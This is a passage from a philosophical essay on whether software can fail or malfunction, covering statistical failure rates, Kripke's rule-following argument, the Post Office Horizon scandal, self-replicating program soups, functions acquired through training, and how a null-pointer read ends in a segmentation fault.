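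Entropic Thoughts extends the rule to people. Their decisions depend on their training and surroundings, so analysts should treat human error as a symptom of a system that needs redesign. The post presents this as a practical standpoint rather than a philosophical claim, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that only the makers err. If the fallback in version B is not a failure of the script because the script only carried out its instructions, then a programmer who wrote that fallback because of bad training has not failed either. The rule may help analysts find hazards, but it does not support blaming programmers.

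### Whether a program can have a failure rate

Part of the dispute over "software never fails" is about what "fail" means. In *Fault, Failure and Reliability Again (short)*, a thread on a mailing list for safety engineers, Holloway (2015) of NASA wrote that "software cannot fail" is correct if "fail" means "wear out". A deterministic program that handles an input properly today will handle it properly tomorrow in the same environment. Avižienis and colleagues count any departure from correct service as a failure, and by that definition software fails often. The two statements are compatible.

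But some engineers draw a substantive conclusion from this view. Ladkin (2015) complained in the same thread that at least two participants thought it meaningless to assess how often software fails. Tudor (2015) argued that a program with one fault is 100% reliable unless it receives the input that exposes the fault, and objected to assigning it a reliability such as one in a thousand.

Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, explain how a deterministic program can have a failure rate. Take a program whose output depends only on its current input d. Let Corr(d) be 1 if the output for d is correct and 0 if it is not. There is nothing random about this function. But inputs arrive with different frequencies, and Pr(d) is the probability that the next one is d. The probability of failure is then

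p = Σ Pr(d) × (1 − Corr(d)), summed over all inputs d

which is the total probability of the inputs that the program gets wrong. If one housing file in 200 lacks its income column, and the specification asks for the mean, version B has p = 0.005. On average, its first wrong figure will come at the 200th file. In an office where every file is complete, the same script has p = 0. Tudor is therefore right that the code alone has no failure rate. A program in a particular use does have one, and whoever relies on it needs to know what it is.

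People can also use the model to work out how much evidence they need. If p were 0.001, the probability of n correct runs in a row would be 0.999ⁿ, which falls below 5% at about n = 3,000. So after 3,000 runs without a failure, one can be 95% confident that p is below 0.001. Reaching 99% confidence takes about 4,600 runs.

Ladkin and Littlewood attach three strict conditions: earlier runs must not affect later ones, future inputs must have exactly the same distribution as past ones, and somebody must detect every failure. Silent failures make the last condition very hard to meet. For example, an office that believed the figure of 42,000 would record version B's run as a success.

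Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, think such models rest on unwarranted assumptions about software. They imagine a program that cannot handle 29 February. It could run without failure from 1 March 2016 to 28 February 2020, or 35,040 hours, and then fail the next day. Ladkin (2022) replies in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process* that the date is an input to this program. The earlier runs did not include 29 February, so they never justified any confidence about it. This is a good defence of the mathematics, but it will not help an engineer who doesn't know that the program reads the date.

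Industrial standards also differ. IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, accepts these statistical methods, while DO-178C, for aircraft software, does not provide for them. Ladkin describes a company whose sensor software predates IEC 61508 and has not failed in decades. Unless the company can use that record as evidence, it may have to replace reliable software with new software that could contain new bugs.

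### Where the design ends

De Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can't Software Malfunction?*, criticise the claim that every problem with software is due either to a hardware failure or to a design error. They point out that this claim gives software engineers broader responsibilities than the makers of other products. They argue that it assumes both that engineers have complete control, meaning that they fully determine a machine's behaviour through the software they write, and that software is a self-contained unit.

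De Haas and Houkes argue against complete control on the grounds that software has become too complex for any technique to find every fault reliably. This is a strong point about blame, since it seems unfair to hold engineers responsible for faults that no available method would have revealed. It is weaker as an argument that software malfunctions, because a fault nobody could have found may still be a design fault.

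Their objection to the idea that software is self-contained is more damaging. Creating and running modern software involves many people and intermediate steps, so its performance can vary, often for the worse, without any hardware failure or design error. The EVE Online patch, for example, would not have caused this problem on a computer whose operating system has no use for a file called boot.ini. Two identical copies on two sound computers could therefore have had very different effects, which makes it harder to argue that there could be no normal copies for comparison.

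Ladkin recounts another case, from a book by Chris Hobbs. Experimenters jammed GPS signals in an area of the North Sea and took a ship through it, and the ship's radar stopped working. The manufacturer said the radar did not use GPS, but the experimenters then asked the makers of its components and learned that one small component relied on GPS signals for timing. The hardware was not broken. The component may have done just what its makers intended, but the radar's makers did not know that their design depended on GPS.

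One could still call this a design error, because the radar's makers should have known what their components relied on. Ladkin seems to lean this way, since he holds that developers of safety-critical systems must understand exactly what their system takes as input. But if "design" covers every part that anyone supplied and every condition under which it runs, "design error" means any problem that is not a hardware failure. The claim that all software problems are design errors would then be true by definition, and we could no longer use it to identify who made a mistake. De Haas and Houkes write on their website, Understanding Software (2025), that there is generally no single, clear answer to what failed, why it failed or who could have anticipated it. Even in version B there was a choice of whom to blame, and a commercial product may contain code by people who have never heard of it.

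## The view that outputs are right or wrong only for someone who interprets them

People who deny that software can malfunction usually accept that hardware can break. A more radical view is that even a breakdown exists only in relation to what somebody wanted from the machine. On this view, a machine only goes through physical changes, and it takes an interpreter to see some of them as outputs and some of those outputs as errors. Turing's errors of conclusion arise only when somebody attaches a meaning to what the machine prints. The philosopher Saul Kripke extends this to errors of functioning.

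### An adder that drops a digit

An electronic adder that handles eight binary digits can represent the numbers from 0 to 255. It adds 20 and 30 correctly, but for 200 and 100 it returns 44. The true sum, 300, is 100101100 in binary, which has nine digits, and the circuit drops the first, leaving 00101100, or 44. In a shop's till this would be a serious error. But a program might use the same circuit to compute a checksum, a number sent with data so that the receiver can detect damage. A simple checksum adds up the data and keeps only the last eight binary digits, so 44 is the correct result.

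One could say that the circuit perfectly computes addition modulo 256 (the remainder after dividing the sum by 256) and was never an ordinary adder. Now suppose that the wire for the first digit of the output breaks, so that this digit is always 0. The circuit then returns 22 for 100 and 50 instead of 150, because the lost digit stood for 128. Most people would call it broken, but like Dewhurst's worn logic gate, it now follows another rule perfectly, which is addition modulo 128.

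Kripke hinted at his argument in a footnote and developed it in lectures that he did not publish. Feser (2012), in *Kripke contra computationalism*, explains it with the help of Jeff Buechner's *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules* (2012). It is easiest to follow with an operation that Kripke invented and called "quus":

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
x quus y = 5, otherwise

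A machine that has only ever handled numbers below 57 has behaved exactly as a machine for either plus or quus would. Somebody then enters 68 and 57 and gets 5. This is a malfunction if the machine's job was to add, but it is correct if the job was to compute quus, in which case 125 would have been the malfunction. A longer record of past sums doesn't settle which job the machine had, because one can always define another quus with a higher threshold.

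Several readers of Feser's post objected that an engineer could open the machine and inspect the wiring. This would show what the machine will do, and it would explain why the eight-digit adder gives 22 for 100 plus 50. But it would not show that the broken wire is a defect, because a designer who wanted sums modulo 128 could have left that wire out on purpose. Similarly, a melted fuse is not necessarily defective, since, as another reader pointed out, fuses are meant to melt.

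It does not help to say that the adder would have returned 150 if it had not malfunctioned. Working out what an unbroken machine would do requires knowing which parts count as broken, and this depends on the function the machine is supposed to compute. Addition covers infinitely many pairs of numbers, but every physical machine eventually jams, melts or runs out of memory, so saying that a machine adds is always an idealisation. Kripke argues that nothing in the machine determines which idealisation to use. The designer can say which function was intended, but that answer comes from outside the machine.

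Stabler disputes this in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, arguing that the standard account of how a physical system computes a function can avoid the circularity. *A new problem for naturalizing logico-mathematical knowledge?* (2026) concludes instead that nothing can follow a logical or mathematical rule through its physical properties alone. This dispute matters less than one might expect to anyone who has to judge whether a machine works. Even if Stabler is right and physics determines which function the adder computes, the shopkeeper still needs a different circuit from the one that suits the checksum.

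*A Sceptical Paradox for Computational Artefacts* applies Kripke's doubts to the common view that a designer's intentions fix what a machine is for. The designer, too, has only ever thought about finitely many sums, so it is unclear what makes it true that the designer meant plus and not quus. If no mental state settles this, intentions cannot fix the machine's function, and the paper looks for an account that does not rely on them.

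This paradox gives the view little support, because it makes what people mean as indeterminate as what machines do. In practice, people don't rely only on a designer's private mental states to decide what a till should do. The designer leaves behind documents, tests and a sales contract, and would convince nobody by insisting that 44 was the intended total for 200 and 100.

### Whether a wall can run a program

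The philosopher John Searle started from the idea that computing means manipulating 0s and 1s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that no physical state is a 0 or a 1 in itself. An observer has to assign it that role, and could do so for almost anything. Searle's example was a wall, which by this reasoning runs a word processor.

The simplest account of what it takes to run a program asks only for a mapping from the system's physical states to the program's states, such that the steps match. Suppose a program goes through the states s₁, s₂ and s₃, while a wall warming in the sun goes through w₁, w₂ and w₃. If w₁ stands for s₁, w₂ for s₂ and w₃ for s₃, then on this account the wall has run the program. If observers have this much freedom, they can always interpret a computer's output as correct. When the broken adder returns 22 for 100 and 50, for example, they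 can take that state to stand for 150.

David Chalmers replies that running a program requires more than a matching sequence of events. The system must also be one that would have followed the program if it had started in another state or received another input. The wall fails this test because the way it warms in the sun would not have changed in the right way if the program's input had been 20 instead of 200.

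Patrick Hayes objected that if everything were a computer, calling something a computer would be vacuous. This objection is weak by itself, since a property that everything has may be uninteresting but still real. But Hayes also described how computers differ from other things. They store patterns, some of which are instructions that change other patterns when the machine carries them out. A wall with a program written on it doesn't do this. Hayes compared computers to "magic paper" on which the writing changes by itself.

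These replies seem to show that a wall does not run a word processor, whatever an observer says. They do much less to show that a machine can go wrong independently of anyone's purposes. The broken adder passes Chalmers's test for addition modulo 128, because it would return the right remainder for any two inputs. Its causal structure shows a departure from ordinary addition only after somebody has made ordinary addition the standard. The replies to Searle therefore do not refute Kripke's argument.

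Symbols also still need to be interpreted. A logic gate that gives a high voltage only if both its inputs are high computes AND if high means 1, and OR if high means 0. Rapaport (2015), in *On the Relation of Computing to the World*, discusses an example by Michael Rescorla in which a program that finds greatest common divisors receives the numerals 115 and 20 and returns 5. That is correct in decimal notation, but in base 13 "115" means 187 and "20" means 26, and their greatest common divisor is 1. Rapaport also recalls an example that Jerry Fodor borrowed from Georges Rey, in which one computer plays chess and another simulates the Six Day War, and both go through identical internal steps. The same final state could represent a lost game of chess on one computer and an accurate account of the war on the other.

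But an interpreter who wants to use the output has far less freedom than Searle's argument implies. The broken adder also returns 22 for 10 and 12. A shopkeeper who reads "22" as 150 will therefore get 10 plus 12 wrong, and no consistent reading of the display makes both totals right. Once people have chosen how to read the symbols and what to use them for, the machine can still make errors that they cannot remove by reinterpreting the output.

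### Judges who can be wrong

Engineers have reached a similar position from practical experience. Brian Randell worked with Avižienis and Laprie on their vocabulary of faults and failures. His *System Complexity, Dependability and Failures* (2008) distinguishes three systems: the system itself, the environment it affects, and a "judgemental system" that determines whether the first has failed. The judge can be a circuit that detects faults during operation, a person holding the specification, or a court of enquiry long afterwards. Randell doesn't leave the decision to the specification alone, because the specification often contributes to the problem. Judges may also have incomplete evidence, disagree with each other, or be judged by a higher system to have failed.

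If a failure were whatever a judge calls one, it would be hard to see how a judge could be mistaken. A higher judge could disagree but not correct anything. *Facing Up to Faults* (Randell, 2004) gives an earlier formulation that avoids this difficulty, in which a system fails if another system judges that it has failed "or could in principle have made" that judgement. Version B of the housing script therefore failed when it printed 42,000, even if nobody in the office ever found out, because somebody with the complete file could have. What a judge would conclude from good evidence is much less subjective than what any judge has actually said.

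The software engineer Ian Sommerville concludes in *Designing for recovery* that failure is a judgement that depends on the observer's expectations, knowledge, role and authority. He describes a hospital system that sometimes reported fewer empty beds than there were. This is plainly a failure if the specification asks for the true number, yet none of the system's users considered it one. They mostly needed to know whether they could admit a patient, and the exact number rarely mattered as long as it was greater than one. When the hospital was very busy, nobody expected an accurate figure, and staff found out about beds by other means.

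The hospital example shows that a specification can demand accuracy that nobody needs. It is weaker evidence that users' opinions determine whether a system has failed. Sommerville also proposes that a system fails when inappropriate behaviour causes its users extra work. An observer could measure whether staff spent extra time looking for beds, and the staff might be so used to this extra work that they no longer thought of it as a failure.

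### Reasons and competing demands

The philosopher Maarten Franssen analyses malfunction in terms of reasons. On his account, calling something a malfunctioning adder means that some feature of it gives people who want to add a reason not to use it. This explains why the word does more than describe the machine, and why the shopkeeper and the checksum programmer can disagree about the same circuit without either being wrong. People can have such a reason without knowing about it. The shopkeeper has a reason to avoid the eight-digit adder even before the first customer spends more than 255.

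*Two Conceptions of Technical Malfunction* (Carrara, 2011) distinguishes two ways of understanding a phrase like "malfunctioning adder". The device may still be an adder, or it may no longer be one. Either way, it lacks the disposition to function as an adder. If it is still an adder, something other than its present behaviour must make it one, as Kripke's argument would also lead one to expect.

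Reasons conflict when people want different things from one system. Buda and Primiero count designers, users, sellers and policy makers among those who set standards, and they define correctness as agreement among all of their demands. They also allow use to change the standard. For instance, some people make pictures by colouring spreadsheet cells, which the designers never planned. This use extends the specification and counts as correct as long as the specification doesn't exclude it, but hacking that violates an explicit requirement does not. Buda and Primiero acknowledge that this permissive account might let some malfunctions pass as correct uses.

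The proposal describes real software over its lifetime better than a fixed specification does, but if correctness required complete agreement, hardly any large system would be correct. Sommerville thinks it is impossible to resolve every conflict over a large system's requirements, so a successful system may satisfy managers but not clinicians. The agreement is between demands rather than opinions, so if the programmer, the housing office and the law all require the mean income, version B's 42,000 is wrong even if everyone involved is satisfied with it.

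### What Google Translate was supposed to do

The demand can be difficult to identify. In January 2016, Google Translate began translating the Ukrainian for "Russia" into Russian as "Mordor", the evil realm in *The Lord of the Rings*. It also turned the name of Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, into "sad little horse". The system had picked up language that some Ukrainians used after Russia annexed Crimea. In *Miscomputation in software* (Petricek, 2017), a fictional class argues about whether this was an error.

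Tau, who believes in mathematical proof, says it was not, because the system followed the specification of its learning algorithms. Alpha replies that this would be true only if the specification had been to run a neural network on text from the Ukrainian internet. Omega suggests the real specification must have been to translate well and accurately, which Tau calls a marketing slogan.

The class then tries to classify the problem by how Google might have fixed it. Beta reasons that if Google removed the offending text from the training data, the data was a bad input and the program contained no mistake, but if Google had to change the algorithm, the program did contain a mistake. Epsilon finds it strange that an error should depend on what somebody did about it later, and this seems right. The repair may help to locate the fault, but the Russian text was the same whichever repair Google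 chose.

Epsilon also argues that nobody knows when a specification is complete, since we learn that "Mordor" is not an accurate translation only when the system produces it. This fairly describes how specifications grow, but a requirement can exist before anyone discovers it. A diplomat who relied on the translation already needed the country's name. The same output might have been a useful finding for a researcher studying wartime slang. Tau is right that "translate accurately" is too vague for a proof, but it is precise enough to rule out "sad little horse" as a minister's name.

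### The Post Office and Horizon

Correctness can be relative to a purpose without being a matter of opinion. Similarly, people chose four minutes as a standard for the mile, but whether a runner meets it is a matter of fact. The British Post Office's Horizon system is a test of this claim because the people who judged its outputs had real power.

Horizon recorded transactions and kept the accounts in Post Office branches. When the accounts showed a shortfall, the Post Office often accused the sub-postmaster who ran the branch of taking the money. One sub-postmaster, Seema Misra, went on trial in 2010. According to *Robustness of software* (Ladkin, 2020), the prosecution attributed the discrepancies to crime mainly by claiming that Horizon was robust. Its counsel conceded that no computer system is perfect, but argued that Misra would have noticed any computer problem. When the defence asked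 how Horizon compared with a bank's system, an expert witness for the prosecution replied that it had been tested against the Post Office's own criteria. The jury convicted Misra, and the judge sentenced her to prison.

In 2019, however, Mr Justice Fraser found in the High Court civil case *Bates v Post Office* that Horizon could process transactions incorrectly and had produced "phantom transactions" that no user had initiated. Such entries are silent failures, so the argument that Misra would have noticed a problem was unsound. Ladkin concludes from the judgment that Horizon was neither reliable as the international standard defines it nor robust in the sense the Post Office's own counsel had proposed. The Court of Appeal quashed Misra's conviction in 2021.

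The Post Office's judgement that Horizon was robust was mistaken because Horizon's records did not match what had happened in the branches. The Post Office used them as records of real transactions, and by that standard a sale for £31.34 has to appear as £31.34. People had set the standard, but whether a transaction had taken place did not depend on what the Post Office or the courts concluded. The High Court's ruling in 2019 did not make the judgement mistaken, since an earlier court had accepted it and Horizon would then have been robust until the ruling changed. The sub-postmasters' disagreement was not enough to make it mistaken either, because guilty ones would have disagreed too.

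Part of the dispute was about what "robust" means. In the international standard, robustness is the degree to which a system functions correctly when it receives invalid inputs or operates under stressful conditions. A system could do well on that measure and still record transactions that never happened. In 2019 the Post Office's counsel used the word to mean that Horizon worked well in "the overwhelming majority of cases" and that controls made lasting shortfalls very unlikely. Ladkin points out that even this definition requires evidence. One would need to know how often transactions fail, how the controls correct them, and whether transactions and controls can fail together, for instance because they depend on the same database.

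How rare an error must be is partly a matter of choice, but the choice has to suit the use. Suppose that each month a bug causes a false shortfall in one branch in 10,000, and theft causes a real one in another branch in 10,000. These rates are invented, but they show the problem. Horizon's accounts are then free of false shortfalls 99.99% of the time, which is certainly an overwhelming majority. If b is the rate of shortfalls from bugs and t the rate from theft, and there are no other causes, the share of shortfalls that are false is

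b / (b + t)

Here, half of the shortfalls are false, so a court that inferred theft from a shortfall alone would be wrong half the time. The same error rate might be acceptable for running a business but disastrous for convicting people. The purposes differ, but the share of false shortfalls does not depend on anyone's opinion.

Facts about the accounts still cannot settle what standard the software should be judged by. An owner who cared only about collecting money might be content with software that invented debts, and by that standard the software would work. Rejecting that standard means appealing to the law or to the interests of the people who would have to pay. The Post Office did not defend Horizon by that standard. In the criminal trials, the prosecution argued that Horizon had processed the transactions correctly.

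## The view that some standards of working need no human judge

People decided what Horizon was supposed to do, but whether it did so was not up to them. Some philosophers think that other things can be supposed to do something without anyone having decided it. Suppose a dinosaur hatched with a heart that could hardly pump. It seems right to call that heart defective, even though there were no people then to want anything from it.

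### What hearts are for

The best-known explanation comes from the philosophers Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise. Animals have hearts today because pumping, unlike the noise, helped their ancestors survive. Pumping is therefore the heart's proper function, meaning what the heart is for, given its history. A heart that cannot pump still has this function because it shares that history. Millikan argues that a thing's present abilities could never set this standard, since a defective heart lacks the ability in question. She also holds that anything with a function can be defective, but Floridi and colleagues deny this for copies of software.

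Paul Sheldon Davies objects that selection history cannot make sense of malfunction. Sullivan-Bissett (2017) sets out and answers this objection in *Malfunction Defended*. On the theory Davies attacks, a trait has the function of doing F if earlier instances of the trait did F, doing F helped their owners leave more offspring than rivals without the trait, and the trait persisted or spread because those offspring inherited it.

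Davies asks what "the trait" covers here, and the peppered moths around Manchester show why this matters. Before 1850 nearly all of them had light wings, which hid them from birds on lichen-covered tree trunks. Then soot killed the lichen and darkened the trunks, and by the end of the century nearly all the moths had dark wings. Selection favoured dark wings, and a light wing in those woods was a different, less successful variant rather than a defective dark wing. Similarly, selection favoured hearts that pump. If "the trait" covers only the favoured variant, a heart that cannot pump falls outside it, and the standard for that variant doesn't apply. If "the trait" covers every variant, the theory assigns functions to the wrong things. For example, light wings would have the function of hiding moths on sooty bark.

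Sullivan-Bissett first points out that this argument does not apply to acquired damage. A heart that pumped for fifty years and then failed did belong to the favoured type, and Davies gives no reason why it must leave the type when it stops pumping. Hearts that never worked properly are a harder case. Sullivan-Bissett proposes that, to count as a heart, such an organ must descend from hearts that spread because they pumped, and its physical structure must have developed in roughly the way theirs did. People with Holt-Oram syndrome, for example, have a mutation in the TBX5 gene and often a hole in the wall between the two sides of the heart. With only one gene at fault, the organ is still recognisably a heart, so it counts as a defective one. A shapeless lump of tissue would not count as a heart. The boundary between the two is vague, but Sullivan-Bissett thinks it depends on which physical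 features selection acted on, not on how people choose to draw it.

This seems a good answer to the objection, but Davies also doubts that the success of a thing's ancestors means it is supposed to do what they did, a deeper problem that Sullivan-Bissett deliberately sets aside. In Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Functions*, Davies rejects such "alleged norms of performance" altogether. A defender can reply that "supposed to" means little more here than that hearts exist because they pump and this one doesn't. This is a minimal norm that nobody has to care about, but it applies without a human judge.

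Millikan, too, has become more doubtful about malfunction. A sperm that never meets an ovum has not done what sperm are for, but there may be nothing wrong with it. Millikan now thinks that most failures are like this, caused by the wrong conditions rather than by a defect in the thing itself. The failure of version B of the housing script could be explained the same way, since the script works on any file with an income column.

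### Programs that copy themselves

Natural selection needs things that copy themselves with small variations, and programs can do this. In the early 1990s the ecologist Thomas Ray wrote a short self-copying program and released it into Tierra, a simulated computer in which programs competed for processor time and memory. Random changes altered some copies. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) recounts that the programs diversified and some became parasites on others. Nobody scored their outputs. In Avida, a later system of the same kind, people did write a fitness function, a rule that gives programs more running time if they carry out extra computations.

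Tierra and Avida both started from a replicator that a person had written, and one could say that its author gave it the purpose of copying. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that started without a replicator, from a "soup" of 131,072 programs of 64 random bytes each. In the programs' language, only ten of the 256 possible bytes are instructions. The software repeatedly picked two programs, joined them end to end, ran the result for a limited number of steps and separated them again. The instructions can copy and change any byte in the joined pair, including the running code, so most encounters alter both programs.

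In 40% of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over the soup within 16,000 rounds. Switching off random mutation made little difference. Only 3 of 1,000 runs of 128 rounds ended in a takeover, so replicators were rarely there from the start. They also arose in other languages, including the machine code of a real processor, the Z80. They never arose in SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, where the shortest replicator the researchers could write by hand was 60 bytes long.

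Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arise mostly because programs interact and modify themselves. *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), a July follow-up from the same Google team, gave a different explanation. The team built a detector that recognises a replicator without waiting for it to take over. In the soup, they had to test about 5 million programs on average before the first replicator appeared. Drawing new programs at random took about 29 million when all bytes were equally likely, but only 450,000 when the researchers made instructions as common as other bytes. Interaction is therefore not an especially good way to find replicators, but replicators need it to spread, because a program needs another program to write its copy on.

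A program that copies itself perfectly can still disappear soon afterwards. When Agüera y Arcas and colleagues put one working replicator into a random soup, it took over within 128 rounds in only 22% of runs. Half the time, a replicator ends up as the second program in a pair, where the first may overwrite it.

### Whether copying is their purpose

The first replicator in a soup has no history of selection, so on Millikan's and Neander's theory it has no function and copies itself by accident. Its later descendants exist because their ancestors copied themselves and displaced programs that did not, which is what the theory requires for a function. If a mutation changes one byte in a descendant and it can no longer copy itself, most of its bytes still match those of its ancestors, but it cannot do what made them common. It then seems defective in the same way as a heart with a hole in it.

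One of the languages that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tried allows a replicator of a single byte, an instruction that copies itself onto the neighbouring program. If a mutation changes that byte, the result is just another instruction, with nothing to mark it as a damaged copier. Sullivan-Bissett's reply does not apply to a replicator this short, because it requires things that resemble their successful ancestors but lack their ability. In this case Davies seems to be right that there are only bytes that copy and bytes that do not.

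"Purpose" also seems too grand a word for what happened in an experiment by Walter Fontana. His programs took other programs as input, and the population often filled up with the identity function, which returns whatever it receives. When it receives a copy of itself, it returns another, so it spreads very well, though some experimenters have banned it as trivial.

People partly decide what counts as a replicator. The detector that Knierim and colleagues built gives each program a score from 0 to 64, and they chose 48 as the threshold. They call this somewhat arbitrary, although any threshold above about 20 gives similar results. One kind of program passes the test wrongly because it shifts itself two bytes in each run. After the test, 56 of its 64 bytes still match, but further runs eventually destroy the part that does the copying. The researchers could recognise this as a false alarm because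 whether a program can go on copying itself does not depend on its score.

So these programs are common because they copy themselves. Calling copying their purpose adds the claim that a copy that fails has fallen short of a standard, which is the idea Davies doubts in the case of hearts. The soup gives no new reason to accept that claim. But anyone who already accepts that selection gives hearts a function has little reason to deny one to the longer replicators, which nobody designed.

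### Computing without an interpreter

These replicators are a long way from tills and housing scripts. Gualtiero Piccinini offers an account that covers ordinary computers. Piccinini (2007), in *Computing Mechanisms*, defines a miscomputation as follows. A machine is computing the function f on the input i, and

f(i) = o₁, but the machine outputs o₂, and o₂ ≠ o₁

The difficulty is in deciding when a machine "is computing the function f". The eight-digit adder with a broken wire returned 22 for 100 and 50. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* explains that, on an account that looks only at causes, a faulty machine must count as computing some other function g. Piccinini can say that it failed to compute f, because computing f is its function, as cooling is a refrigerator's.

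On this account, a computing system is an organised set of parts whose function is to turn strings of digits into other strings according to a general rule. A digit is a physical state, such as a high or low voltage, that the parts respond to differently from other states. It need not stand for anything, so no interpreter has to say what it means. A machine that sorts strings can get the order wrong even if the strings are meaningless.

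Miscomputing is therefore different from misrepresenting. *The Importance of Miscomputation*, a blog post by Piccinini, gives the example of Intel's Pentium chip, which the company recalled because a flaw in its arithmetic unit produced wrong results. Piccinini adds that a system can compute correctly with false data, and that a miscomputation can give a true answer by chance. Version B correctly averages the row numbers but misrepresents the result by labelling it as income.

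Piccinini's account thus needs no one to interpret the symbols. Whether it needs people at all depends on where functions come from, and Piccinini stayed neutral about that in 2007. But besides broken parts, the list of miscomputations in *Computing Mechanisms* includes chips that don't compute what their designers intended and instructions that don't play the role the programmer intended.

Dong and Piccinini give a fuller answer in a later blog post, *Rethinking Functions*. They say a trait's function is its regular contribution to an organism's goals, such as survival, whatever the trait's history. If a bacterium acquires a gene for antibiotic resistance from another bacterium, the gene immediately has a function in the bacterium that acquired it. Critics objected that if pneumonia stopped most lungs from supplying oxygen, lungs would no longer make a regular contribution and would lose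 their function. Dong and Piccinini reply that the function of lungs is what they contribute when they do contribute. One of the critics, Fabian Hundertmark, suspects that this reply counts too many things as functions. If releasing eggs could be a function of wombs without any womb ever releasing one, wombs might have that function simply because releasing eggs would be useful.

For tools, Dong and Piccinini hold that the relevant goals are the users' goals. A calculator has the function of adding if it regularly helps people who want to add, even if somebody invented it by accident. Their account therefore needs people as users, though not as interpreters, and whether the broken adder miscomputes again depends on what its users need.

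### What training selects for

Neural networks are an intermediate case. Their behaviour depends on many numbers called weights, which nobody writes by hand. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to lower the loss, a measure of how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. If this is a form of selection, a trained network may have proper functions that no programmer gave it.

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, make a case of this kind for language models. They ask whether a model's internal states can be about things in the world without a human reader to supply the meaning. On the theories they draw on, a state must carry information about something, as smoke carries information about fire, and a history of selection or learning must have given it the function of carrying that information. For example, certain neurons in the brain's visual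 area V1 have the function of detecting edges, so such a neuron misrepresents when it fires and there is no edge. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that if training has given a model's internal state the function of representing X, activating it for Y is an error.

There is some evidence that models' states carry such information. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite work in which researchers predicted the coordinates of cities from language models' representations more accurately than chance. In another study, researchers gave the language model GPT-3 the numerical codes for some colour words, and it then did well at producing the codes for others.

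*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) objects that models only inherit this connection to the world from the people who wrote their training text, and that "inheritance is not possession". This may not defeat the view, because on a selection theory the source of the information matters less than whether training kept a state because it carried that information. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes another difference from evolution, that mutations are random while training moves the weights directly towards lower loss. That also seems a minor problem, since these theories already allow learning to create functions.

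A more serious problem is determining which function training has created. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) recalls a complaint by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose toads snap at small dark moving things, all of which are flies where the toads live. Selection may have given their eyes the function of detecting flies or of detecting small dark moving things, and the toads' history fits both descriptions. But whether a toad that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake depends on which description is correct.

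Suppose the housing office trains a small network to flag files without incomes. In the training data, every such file happens to have "draft" in its name, and no complete file does. The network learns to respond to "draft", and its loss falls almost to zero. Later it flags a complete file called "draft 2" and lets through a final version with no incomes. The office would call both mistakes. But if a network's function is whatever training favoured it for, this one is working perfectly, because responding to "draft" is what lowered its loss.

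More training can change what a network is for. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) compares this to Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy because children played with it and its makers developed it further. Language models first learn to predict the next word, and many then go through reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this second stage, people compare answers, a separate network learns to predict their preferences, and training adjusts the model to score well with that network. *A Categorical Analysis* reports Coelho Mollo and Millière's later view that this stage can give a model functions that involve the world. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) points out that the two stages favour different things, so they may set different conditions for success.

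The second stage brings the selection closer to what people want, but a high score means only that people are predicted to prefer an answer, and they may prefer answers that are wrong. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, predicts that such feedback will improve how well answers fit the conversation before it makes them more accurate, and proposes to test this. Reynolds also argues that a system can have states with real content and still have no means of catching new errors. For example, a laboratory may report that a sample contains 3.2 mg of lead, and a model with only text to go on may produce the same sentence because such numbers are common in reports. The sentence is true under the same conditions in both cases, but only the laboratory has calibration records and later checks that could expose a mistake.

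Unlike the evolution of hearts, training depends on people, who choose the data and the loss and supply the preferences. But they cannot change afterwards which behaviour the training favoured, so the office's annoyance about "draft 2" has no effect on the function the network acquired.

### Functions that users do not share

If Millikan and Neander are right, the dinosaur's heart fell short of a standard that no person had set, so "working" is not a purely human judgement. Dong and Piccinini reach the same conclusion for a different reason, which is that the animal needed its heart to stay alive whether or not anyone was watching. Davies's view is the only one on which the heart was merely different from other hearts. Anyone who claims that every standard of working is human must therefore reject both theories of function, and a point about software is a weak reason to do so.

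Much less follows for tools. Even in living things, what selection favoured may not be what anyone now wants. The human body presumably stores fat readily because this helped people survive famines, but many people today wish it stored fat less efficiently. A computer worm that spreads from machine to machine and erases the housing office's files does very well by the standard of the soup, but that gives the office no reason to want it.

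Dong and Piccinini point out that markets also select products, because companies whose products perform badly go out of business. A widely used program can therefore have a history of being selected by people, but people can select for the wrong thing. Version B might spread to every housing office in the country because managers like a script that never stops with an error message. By Millikan's standard, never stopping could then become its proper function, even though it would still print 42,000 for an office that needed to know what households earn.

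## Whether a crash differs in kind from a wrong output

Anyone can see that a script has stopped with an error message, but noticing that 42,000 is the wrong figure for household income takes some idea of what households earn. Someone who thinks that "working" is a human judgement might therefore make an exception for crashes, since the computer detects them by itself. How much they concede by doing so depends on what the computer detects.

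### From a bad address to a dead program

In the C language, a pointer is a variable that holds a memory address. Suppose a pointer still holds 0 because the programmer forgot to set it, and the program then reads from that address. On an ordinary Linux computer, five things follow:

1. The processor starts an instruction that reads from address 0.
2. A circuit in the processor looks the address up in a table, which the operating system has filled in to show which addresses this program may use.
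3. The table has no valid entry for address 0, so the circuit triggers a trap. The processor suspends the program and jumps to a routine in the operating system.
4. The routine checks the address against the operating system's own list of the memory that belongs to the program. Address 0 is not on the list, so the operating system sends the program a signal called SIGSEGV, short for "segmentation violation".
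5. If the programmer has written a routine to handle this signal, it now runs. If not, the operating system ends the program.

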